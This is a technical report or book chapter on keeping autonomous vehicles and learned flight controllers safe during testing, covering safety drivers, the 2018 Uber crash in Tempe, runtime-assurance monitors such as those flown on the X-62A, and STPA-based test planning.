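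Many experiments also give the driver a warning. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator study at Delft University of Technology in which participants did a memory task while the car drove itself at 100 kilometres per hour. A takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automated driving began, when the car was 7 seconds from a collision site. Each participant went through this nine times. This design suits a finished car that alerts its owner to take over, but a safety driver may wait weeks for a failure and may get no warning.

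*Small Talk, Big Impact* (2025) tried to reproduce the boredom on a closed track. Participants sat idle in a real automated vehicle, with a safety driver on board, for seven identical three-minute laps intended to cause passive fatigue, the tiredness of having too little to do. Near the end, a conversational AI program talked with them for two minutes to test whether this would help. The laps took 21 minutes in total, which is a small part of a working shift.

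A realistic experiment would take a very long time. If a car fails once in 1,000 miles, researchers need 300,000 miles of driving to observe 300 failures, which takes 10,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. Wang and Zhou avoided this by using records of everyday driving. They compared 308 cases in which the assistance switched off as the car approached a vehicle ahead with cases in which it stayed on. This comparison shows what tends to precede a takeover, but not how often a driver should have taken over and didn't.

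Average takeover times can also mislead a team, because a plan based on the average allows too little time whenever the supervisor is slower than that. Wang and Zhou cite earlier work in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency, though people react faster in an emergency. At 18 metres per second, a vehicle travels 90 metres during a 5-second delay before braking begins.

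### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving software. One safety supervisor sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera.

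| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Safety supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman about 107 metres ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
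| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looking down |
| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and the supervisor braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software had tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use them to calculate her direction. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

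Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, without alerting the supervisor. If braking as hard as its limits allowed could still prevent the collision after the pause, the software did so. If braking could only make the impact less severe, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

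The Volvo also had factory-installed automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, varying the woman's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

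Both kinds of emergency braking were unavailable, so preventing the collision depended on the supervisor. According to the NTSB, the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the woman. She was then entering the next lane and was within a driver's normal field of view. The agency calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time.

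This estimate is cautious. At 20 metres per second, with the 0.92 *g* of braking that police measured on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop. That left the driver 52 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to react. A supervisor with the 2.5-second delay of the earlier example would have stopped the car just in time. If the same supervisor had braked at only 7 metres per second squared, the car would have reached the woman's path at about 8 metres per second, or 18 miles per hour, but she might have moved out of the way by then.

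### One supervisor and little oversight

The supervisor's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In roughly the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

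The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. The agency reviewed research from settings such as air traffic control and industrial monitoring, which found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This supports the direction of Koopman's argument, although it doesn't show where the danger is greatest.

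Uber used to put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both tasks to one person, after installing a tablet that made recording easier. The company said this let it run more cars, but the remaining supervisor now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to notice if she watched television.

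The inward-facing camera had recorded the supervisor, so the company could have noticed what she was doing. Managers rarely reviewed the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported a violation. Through these reviews, they caught 18 supervisors breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. They dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this supervisor's videos before the crash.

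Uber had no dedicated safety manager for the tests and no formal safety plan. It trained supervisors for people crossing roads away from crosswalks but didn't design the software to expect them. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of such tests. It ruled out fatigue and lack of training on the supervisor's part.

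### Remedies and the evidence for them

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person in the car again. The NTSB welcomed the change but had no data on how much safer it made the tests. If each person independently misses one failure in 20, both miss one in 400. But two people in the same car can become bored together or distract each other. If half of each person's misses come from such shared causes, the pair misses about one in 40, half as often as one person alone. A passenger who can't reach the brake also has to warn the driver, and a car at the Tempe vehicle's speed travels 20 metres during a one-second warning. The second person may help more by discouraging the driver from distractions such as watching television.

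Uber also cut the time supervisors could drive from 10 hours a day to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after 2 hours. This is sensible protection against fatigue, but boredom can set in much sooner. The new limits would not have prevented the Tempe crash, which happened about 45 minutes into the supervisor's driving and 19 minutes into a stretch of autonomous driving.

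**Gaze monitoring** addresses that problem more directly. Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the supervisor looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a manager. On the night of the crash, a chime after three seconds would have left the supervisor three seconds to look up, understand and brake, which might have been enough. An earlier alert would have been more useful, because the 26.5-second glance came more than 20 minutes before the crash and a manager who received a report of it could have ended the test in time. But a camera can confirm only where someone is looking, and a bored supervisor can stare at the road without taking much in.

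A team can also use **injected faults**, making the system misbehave on purpose to see whether the supervisor responds. Airport security staff get similar practice when software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. Uber's earlier training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Such exercises teach people how to react, but they can't ensure that the same people will be watching the road months later. The drivers in Wang, He and colleagues' simulator still missed one failure in seven after experiencing a single practice failure.

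Injecting faults without warning during ordinary shifts would test supervisors' attention as well as their skill, and could let the team measure the miss rate. As with the fuel valve, 300 caught faults in a row would put that rate below about 1%. Confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 faults, so no team should rely on such a figure. The team also has to inject the faults where a missed one can't hurt anybody, such as on a closed track, and supervisors may be more alert there than on a familiar road.

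The main industry guidance is J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It covers road tests of prototypes with a trained test driver on board. The 2020 revision added an industry consortium's advice on how to select, train and oversee these drivers, and changed the document from an information report to a recommended practice. It remains voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A 2015 version already discussed training and oversight, and the Tempe crash happened three years later. Publishing good advice is not enough, because a company can formally follow J3018 without watching the videos it records of its drivers.

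Lowering speed has the firmest support because its effect on stopping distance can be calculated. After the crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. With a 2.5-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, this reduces the distance at which the supervisor must recognise a hazard from 79 metres to 37. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, after changing its own radar frequency, and removed the one-second pause. Both changes can help even when the supervisor is looking at a phone.

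### Supervising from a distance

A supervisor outside the vehicle must complete the same five steps with less information and more delay. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return, a car at 18 metres per second travels another 9 metres, so the supervisor must recognise the hazard from 77 metres instead of 68. The supervisor can't feel the car swerve or hear a tyre burst unless the car has sensors for it. After the Cruise collision in 2023, nobody was in the car to get out and look for the pedestrian. If the connection is lost, the supervisor can't intervene at all.

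Watching several vehicles divides the supervisor's attention. If one person checks ten screens in turn for a second each, every car goes unwatched for nine seconds at a time. At 18 metres per second, a car travels 162 metres in that time, more than twice the distance needed to notice a hazard and stop. Even an alert supervisor in this position can't reliably prevent a sudden collision.

One person can look after several vehicles if each can stop safely by itself and wait for help, but requests may coincide. If each of ten cars needs two minutes of help an hour, a car that stops has roughly a 30% chance of having to wait, because the other nine occupy the supervisor for about 18 minutes of each hour. Cars running the same software may also stop together, for example when a traffic light fails or a network goes down, and then most of them have to wait.

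Research on remote supervision often covers only how well people detect hazards. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University watched for hazards from a desk with several displays. In one scenario, eight vehicles surrounded a simulated car. In the other, 14 drones surrounded a simulated aircraft at three heights. The participants wore a vest that could indicate a hazard's position by vibrating. They reported what they observed but did not control anything, so a study like this can show whether people notice and locate a hazard, but not whether they could stop the vehicle in time.

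There are also fewer rules for remote supervisors than for those on board. SAE excludes remote test drivers from the 2020 version of J3018. A 2015 order from Arizona's governor allowed companies to test with nobody in the car as long as someone outside it could direct its movement if necessary. A second order in March 2018 required companies testing without anyone on board to declare that their cars could reach a minimal risk condition, such as a complete stop. According to the NTSB, the state had no process for checking these declarations, and companies could submit them up to 60 days after testing began.

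California's 2018 rules for tests without a driver on board require the company to monitor the car and its communication link continuously, but do not limit how many cars one person may monitor. The state proposed a broad revision in 2025, so a team planning a test there in late 2026 has to check which version is in force. The British government's code of practice for vehicle trials allows safety operators to be outside the vehicle, as long as they are ready and able to take control.

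A team can easily comply on paper with a rule that somebody must be able to take control, without showing that the person can stop a vehicle in time. To test this for a remotely supervised car, the team can place a dummy in front of it on a closed track, run it at the planned speed with the remote link's normal delay, and measure where it stops. If the supervisor can't stop it in time, the decision to brake has to be made on board.

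## Automatic monitors that take control from a learned system

A monitor on board a vehicle can act without a video link or a supervisor watching. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover. At about the third call, the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

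The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue. In runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor watches a complex controller and replaces or corrects its commands near a limit. Auto GCAS only had to predict that the aircraft would hit the ground and had no information about why it was diving. The same design can therefore supervise a learned controller whose choices nobody can explain.

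### One pass through the loop

Suppose a test vehicle with a learned controller is driving towards a line it must not cross, and the monitor checks it ten times a second. Each check has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as holding the present throttle.
2. The monitor uses a simple model of the vehicle to predict its position and speed a tenth of a second later if it follows the command.
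3. The switching logic tests whether the backup controller could still stop the vehicle short of the line from there.
4. If it could, the vehicle receives the proposed command unchanged. Otherwise the backup controller brakes.

The test applies to the predicted state because a vehicle that can only just stop now may be unable to stop after another tenth of a second at full throttle.

Engineers can carry out the third step in two ways. They can calculate the acceptable states in advance and store the answer, which leaves the onboard computer little to do, but this calculation may be too difficult for an aircraft with many changing variables. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre on every pass. It then needs to examine only one path, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

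The simulated manoeuvre must also end in a safe state that the vehicle can maintain, which for a spacecraft might be an orbit that stays clear of other craft. If the manoeuvre reaches such a state without breaking a limit, a prediction of a few seconds is enough to show that the vehicle can stay safe afterwards, at least until its fuel runs low.

### The safe set and the recoverable set

A state is a combination of position, speed and whatever else the model tracks. The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment. The recoverable set is smaller, and contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the system inside the safe set from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".)

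In their example, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It is still in the safe set because it hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller before the car leaves the recoverable set, the states from which it can still avoid a collision. After that, the backup controller can only make the collision less severe.

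For a vehicle driving straight at a boundary, engineers can calculate the edge of the recoverable set by hand. If *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* the largest error in its measured position, the backup controller needs

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

Suppose the vehicle travels at 15 metres per second, the delay is 0.6 seconds, the brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, and its position estimate may be off by 5 metres. It then covers 9 metres before the brakes act and 37.5 metres while braking. With 5 metres added for the position error, the monitor must take control at least 51.5 metres before the boundary.

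| Case | Distance during delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Position error (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 9 | 37.5 | 5 | 51.5 |
| Delay doubled to 1.2 s | 18 | 37.5 | 5 | 60.5 |
| Braking halved to 1.5 m/s² | 9 | 75 | 5 | 89 |
| Speed doubled to 30 m/s | 18 | 150 | 5 | 173 |

Doubling the delay adds 9 metres, which is harmless if the team knows about it and moves the threshold. If the team leaves the threshold at 51.5 metres, the vehicle crosses the boundary at about 5 metres per second. If the vehicle is also 5 metres closer to the boundary than its measured position indicates, it crosses at about 7 metres per second.

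The formula assumes that the vehicle holds its speed during the delay, but the learned controller may be accelerating it. If the vehicle gains 2 metres per second every second until the brakes act, it needs 58.1 metres to stop instead of 51.5. A careful designer therefore assumes the worst command the controller could give during the delay.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces this design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998. In Simplex, a high-performance controller operates the system, and a simpler controller that engineers trust more protects it. Sha discussed Simplex for aerospace in 2001 and described the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". By 2013, researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory were calling the design "run time assurance".

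ASTM International, a standards body, turned the idea into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269. The first edition was *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), and the second is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). In the standard, a "complex function" is a learned controller or any other component that lacks the usual evidence of safety. Four trusted components surround it: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a backup controller called the "recovery function".

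ASTM distinguishes between the limit the aircraft must stay within and the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the example, the limit is the boundary line and the threshold is 51.5 metres before it. If the aircraft crosses the line, the standard counts this as a failure of the runtime assurance system, which is the part engineers can verify, even if the learned controller flew it there.

They also have to check that, in all the conditions where the learned controller will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can recover from it. Suppose the harbour team wants to test its boat in winds of up to 30 knots, but the backup controller can hold a course only up to 20. Above 20 knots, the backup couldn't correct a wrong turn even if the monitor detected it, so the team can either build a better backup or stay ashore in those winds.

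The monitor, the switch and the backup must also meet the assurance level that the learned controller's job would require. If a failure in that job could destroy the aircraft, all three need the strictest level. Runtime assurance therefore still requires verification, but of simpler components. Developers can then upgrade the learned controller after certification with few changes to the approval.

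### Changing a command as little as possible

If a monitor applies full braking and returns control as soon as the danger passes, the learned controller may accelerate again, and the two may alternate several times a second. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out brakes and actuators. Engineers can prevent it by latching the switch, so that the backup controller stays in control until some condition holds or a person resets the switch.

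Another design alters the proposed command just enough to keep the system inside the recoverable set. It uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the learned controller requests command *r*, the monitor sends the command *u* that

minimises ‖*u* − *r*‖², subject to d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

The first part keeps the new command as close as possible to the request. The condition limits how fast *h* can fall. The designer chooses α, a function that is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. Far from the edge, α(*h*) is large, so *h* can fall quickly and most requests go through unchanged. At the edge, *h* cannot fall at all.

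Suppose the harbour boat could change speed instantly and *h* is its distance from the pier in metres. If the boat heads straight for the pier at *u* metres per second, *h* falls by *u* metres every second. With α(*h*) = 0.2*h*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 0.2*h*. If the controller requests 5 metres per second, the monitor doesn't change the request until the boat is closer than 25 metres. At 20 metres it allows 4 metres per second, and at 10 metres it allows 2.

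The real boat coasts for 30 metres from 5 metres per second, so with this *h* it could hit the pier even though the arithmetic is correct. The team would have to define *h* as the room that would be left after the boat coasted to a stop. Finding a suitable *h* is often the hard part, because it requires knowing the recoverable set. If there are several limits, each adds a condition, and the designer has to show that there is always at least one available command that satisfies them all.

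### The X-62A

The best-known tests of learned controllers under a monitor used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified for experiments. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's protection system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. William Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the experience "disconcerting", because things seem to get worse for a moment before they improve.

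In the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, run with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the aircraft carried software that had learned to dogfight in billions of simulations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so developers added them before the flights. A controller trained without them could have won simulated fights with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft.

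According to Defense News, flight tests with the software took place in December 2022 and April 2023. In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. It flew defensively at first and offensively later, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The two pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over. Officials kept the results of the dogfights secret.

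*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, states that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Under the 3/*n* rule, even 21 flights of identical software without a takeover would be consistent with needing one in every seven flights. Because the software kept changing, the absence of takeovers is even weaker evidence about the AI. The team could still justify flying because the safety trips stayed the same throughout.

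Gray told The Air Current that every flight test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. This is plausible for hazards that the trips cover, such as pulling too many *g*. But a *g* limit doesn't detect other aircraft, so for the dogfights the claim also depends on the pilots and on the rules for keeping the aircraft apart. Kohler, Defense News and Air & Space Forces Magazine report only that pilots didn't have to intervene. They don't give the number of automatic trips during the programme, which would help outsiders judge the claim.

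*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes layers of protection for a hypothetical test on the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet. A neural network would fly the aircraft into formation with another, while a monitor based on barrier functions would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test area. If the aircraft approached the limits of its restricted envelope, safety trips would disconnect both the network and the monitor. The safety pilot would be the last layer, and would have room to recover because the trips act well inside the aircraft's true limits.

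### Flights and simulations since the dogfights

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions (2024)* describes a simulation that used a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data. A controller trained by reinforcement learning flew towards another aircraft, and the monitor had to command an evasive manoeuvre. This tested whether a monitor designed with a simpler model could also protect an aircraft that was simulated more realistically.

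Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report real flights on the X-62A in September 2024. Their monitor, Guardrails, also draws on barrier functions, but it blends two commands instead of searching for the closest safe one. It repeatedly simulates a level 180-degree turn, its backup manoeuvre, to calculate how much margin *h* the aircraft has. The command it sends is

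(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−β*h*) inside the recoverable set, and β is a number the designers choose. On the edge, *h* is zero and the backup has full control. When β*h* is 1, the backup's share is about 37%, and when β*h* is 3, it is about 5%.

Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and *g*. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The measured force exceeded the *g* limits by fractions of a *g*, because the aircraft's real actuators were more complicated than the model. When the pilot pushed towards the lowest permitted altitude, the aircraft bobbed up and down, and the monitor began intervening relatively far above that altitude.

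The flights show that this kind of monitor can work on a real fighter. They are weaker evidence that it would work with a learned controller, because a network might issue dangerous commands that a test pilot wouldn't think to try. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety systems, so an independent replication would be valuable.

There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning (2025)* treated the ACE flights as the X-62A's most recent, apparently without accounting for the Guardrails flights. It described two follow-on programmes, AIR and VENOM, as plans. AIR would study air combat with several AI agents and incomplete information, and VENOM would use F-16s in their operational configuration as test aircraft. Neither that paper nor the 2026 report by Singletary and colleagues gives results from AI-controlled X-62A flights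 in 2025 or 2026.

### A watchdog for test vehicles

A monitor can belong to the test equipment instead of the finished product. Engineers often call this kind of monitor a watchdog. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook refers testers to *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, a 2015 paper by Scheidt and colleagues, for a system meant for safely testing autonomy in complex, interactive environments. The department recommends that a watchdog detect hardware, software and environmental problems, and that it recover the vehicle so that the team can restart and continue testing. It should also check commands, which offers some protection if someone has corrupted the software under test.

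Several programmes can use the same watchdog, which saves money and lets them combine their test results. If ten teams each stage 300 emergencies with identical equipment on the same type of vehicle, and the watchdog succeeds every time, its failure rate by the 3/*n* rule is below about 0.1%, compared with 1% for a single team. The result may not apply to a heavier vehicle, which takes longer to stop.

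### How retraining can weaken a monitor

Hobbs and colleagues argue in their tutorial that engineers don't have to verify a monitor again when the learned controller changes. But the earlier verification results apply only if the new controller doesn't create more of the dangers that the monitor misses.

Suppose the harbour boat makes 100 dangerous turns in 1,000 crossings. Most are slow drifts towards the pier, and the monitor catches 95 of the 100, which leaves 5 collisions. After retraining, the boat makes only 40 dangerous turns, but more of them are sudden swerves close to the pier. The monitor catches 30 of the 40, which leaves 10 collisions, twice as many as before, even though the controller by itself is safer.

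Researchers who simulated automated driving with a learned controller and a separate monitor found that some training made the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. A team can keep the monitor's software after retraining the controller, but it should therefore test the two together before relying on the old rate of missed dangers.

### Limits that are hard to draw

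The vehicle in the worked example needs 51.5 metres to stop on a dry road, or 89 metres if rain halves its braking. The monitor has to either estimate the road's grip or always allow 89 metres, which makes it intervene 37.5 metres too early on dry roads. If it relies on an estimate, engineers have to verify the estimate too, because it becomes part of the safety equipment.

A monitor enforces only the limits it is given. During some of the Guardrails flights, the X-62A lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on its pitch and its angle to the airflow. An aeroplane can stay above its minimum altitude and inside its permitted area while becoming too slow to manoeuvre. The experimenters found this gap with a pilot on board who could take over, but on an uncrewed aircraft, a missing limit could go unnoticed until a crash.

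### Needless interventions

The developers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first among their requirements and "do not interfere" second, ahead of "prevent collisions". The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

To decide which automatic pull-ups counted as a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and start recovering when they felt they had to. From these tests, they decided that a pull-up with less than 1.5 seconds to spare was not a nuisance. Applied to the vehicle at 15 metres per second, this rule would allow the monitor to act up to 22.5 metres early, or 74 metres from the boundary. A test team can accept earlier interventions than a fighter pilot would, though it loses part of a run each time.

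Even a very low false-alarm rate matters when a monitor checks constantly. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per million checks would stop the vehicle about every 28 hours. Requiring two alarms in a row would remove most of these if they were isolated errors, but would add another 0.1 seconds of delay, during which the vehicle would travel 1.5 metres. It wouldn't help against a faulty sensor that keeps giving the same wrong reading.

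### What the monitor measures with

A monitor is weaker when it shares sensors with the learned controller, as the satellite receiver on the harbour boat showed. The input manager in ASTM's design catches some bad data by checking it for consistency. If the boat's measured position jumps 60 metres in a tenth of a second, the implied speed is 600 metres per second, so the input manager can reject the reading. But if the receiver's error grows by half a metre per second, it also reaches 60 metres after two minutes, and detecting it takes a second source of position because each reading looks plausible.

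Designers must also decide what happens when the monitor loses a measurement it needs. Auto GCAS is not allowed to start a manoeuvre if a system it depends on has failed, because with a faulty attitude reading it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. A monitor on a slow ground vehicle can stop the vehicle when it loses a measurement.

Cameras are harder to check because a network has to interpret the image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System (2026)* describes proposed guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA, for monitoring a learned component's input, output, and internal representation of the situation. The paper proposes discarding the network's answer if the network hasn't found enough features relevant to its task. This check might reject a landing estimate based on a patch of cloud, but it can't locate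 the runway, so the backup controller would still need another way to navigate.

### More than one vehicle

When a neighbour is moving, the recoverable set depends on what the neighbour does next. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial gives the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. At 31 metres the wingman is still far enough away, but may be closing too fast to avoid coming within 30 metres.

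Two of the vehicles from the worked example, driving straight at each other, need 103 metres between them if both monitors brake in time. If one monitor doesn't respond, the other vehicle can stop in time and still be hit. A monitor that can steer may do better, but two vehicles may swerve to the same side. Designers can have the vehicles exchange plans, but this adds a radio link that can fail. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty in the formation test they analysed by having the lead aircraft fly a planned manoeuvre with limited deviations and making the wingman responsible for avoiding the lead.

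Monitors on the same vehicle can also conflict, as when an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground by crossing the boundary. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but according to the tutorial, integration greatly increases cost and development time. If people live just beyond the boundary, the team should decide before the flight which limit takes priority.

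### Separating the controller's behaviour from the monitor's

A monitor that makes small corrections can make a bad controller look good. In one Guardrails test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft into forbidden airspace, while the monitor kept it flying neatly along the edge. Because the flight path alone can hide this, the team needs to record both the command the controller requested and the command the vehicle received. The team can then measure how long the monitor was in control and how much it changed the commands.

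The team can also run the monitor without giving it authority to act. In Have Raider, an earlier test of an autonomous wingman, an automatic system for avoiding other aircraft only recorded when it would have taken over, and the safety pilot was responsible for preventing collisions. This does not affect the controller's behaviour, and it lets engineers compare the monitor's timing with the pilot's judgement. Without a pilot on board, the team would need other protection during these runs, such as the harbour's floating barrier and an empty pier.

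## How a test plan is built around containment

A test can have a safety pilot, an onboard monitor and a termination device and still go wrong if two people each expect the other to act. In a test plan, the team sets out what it wants to learn, what could go wrong, and who or what will stop the system.

Suppose a team wants to fly an uncrewed aircraft that weighs 25 kilograms and cruises at 40 metres per second, 300 metres above the ground. Its developers trained the controller by reinforcement learning and then froze it. The aircraft also carries a monitor, a conventional autopilot as a backup, and a termination device that moves the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide. Control and termination commands travel over separate radio links. The aircraft and the figures in its plan are invented.

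### From the objective to the hazards

"Test the controller in wind" is too vague an objective, because nobody could tell when the team had finished. A better one is to find out whether the learned controller can search a square kilometre in winds of up to 10 metres per second without leaving that area. This objective also shows which risks the team can avoid, since it doesn't require flying at night or near other aircraft.

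Next, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent. For *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) drew up such a list with test managers at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It covers harm to people and property, entry into prohibited airspace, and lost test data. Lost data is included because the team would have to repeat the flight, with the same risks, to replace it.

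The team then works out which conditions could lead to those losses. In an archive of several hundred "test hazards" at Edwards, Montes found that only 40% were hazards in this sense. The others were accidents or specific causes of accidents. If a plan lists "collision" as the hazard, the crew can only respond once the aircraft have hit each other, whereas listing "closer than 500 feet" leaves the pilot time to turn away.

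### Four questions about a stop command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding hazards. Many older methods focus on which parts might fail. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works but a person or program gives the wrong command, which makes it useful for learned controllers.

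The analysis has four steps. The team identifies the losses and hazards, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. For every command in the diagram, the team looks for ways the command could be unsafe. Finally, it works out how each unsafe command could happen.

On this aircraft, the learned controller commands the control surfaces, and the monitor can transfer control of them to the autopilot. The safety supervisor can order an abort over the control link, and the range safety officer can order termination over the other link. Both rely on position reports from the aircraft.

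According to the Department of Defense, a command can be unsafe because it is missing, someone gives it when they shouldn't, its timing or order is wrong, or it lasts too long or not long enough. In the last step of STPA, the team also has to consider correct commands that the aircraft doesn't carry out.

| Problem with the stop | How it could happen | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The officer's screen has frozen on an old, safe position | Show the age of each position report |
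| Given wrongly | The supervisor aborts just after take-off, and the aircraft turns before it has enough height | Use a different abort route below 100 metres |
| Given too late | The officer waits to see whether the aircraft will turn back | Draw a line on the map at which termination is compulsory |
| Ended too soon | The supervisor returns control before the autopilot has levelled the aircraft | Lock out the learned controller for 10 seconds |
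| Not obeyed | The wing blocks the antenna during a steep turn | Fit a second antenna on the other side |

A precaution against one problem can make another worse. Moving the termination line inwards reduces the chance of acting too late, but the officer will then destroy more aircraft that would have turned back. The team has to consider the whole table before choosing a distance.

### What the analysis adds

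Montes, then a US Air Force major, tried the method on a real project at the Air Force Test Pilot School, where students were testing software that flew one aircraft in formation with another. Both aircraft had pilots aboard, and the software used programmed rules rather than a learned controller.

The students spent about 10 hours on a conventional safety plan. It listed one hazard, a mid-air collision during formation manoeuvres, with three causes: aircrew error, software error, and losing sight of the other aircraft. Montes spent about 60 hours on an STPA plan and identified 392 unsafe control actions. The resulting plan had 46 precautions, 28 of which were not in the students' plan.

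The counts alone are weak evidence, because an analyst can divide one cause into dozens of commands. Some of the individual findings are more convincing. A pilot in the following aircraft had to enter the vertical gap it should keep, and the panel required an extra digit, so a pilot who forgot the final zero of 600 feet would have set a gap of 60 feet. Montes added a rule that the pilot read each entry aloud to the safety pilot. He also noticed that the lead pilot's display did not show whether the other aircraft had received a command, so he had the crews confirm receipt by radio.

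The conventional plan also had an advantage, which was that it set a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground. The STPA plan measured height only from sea level, which is less helpful near mountains, so it makes sense to have experienced testers review an STPA plan as well.

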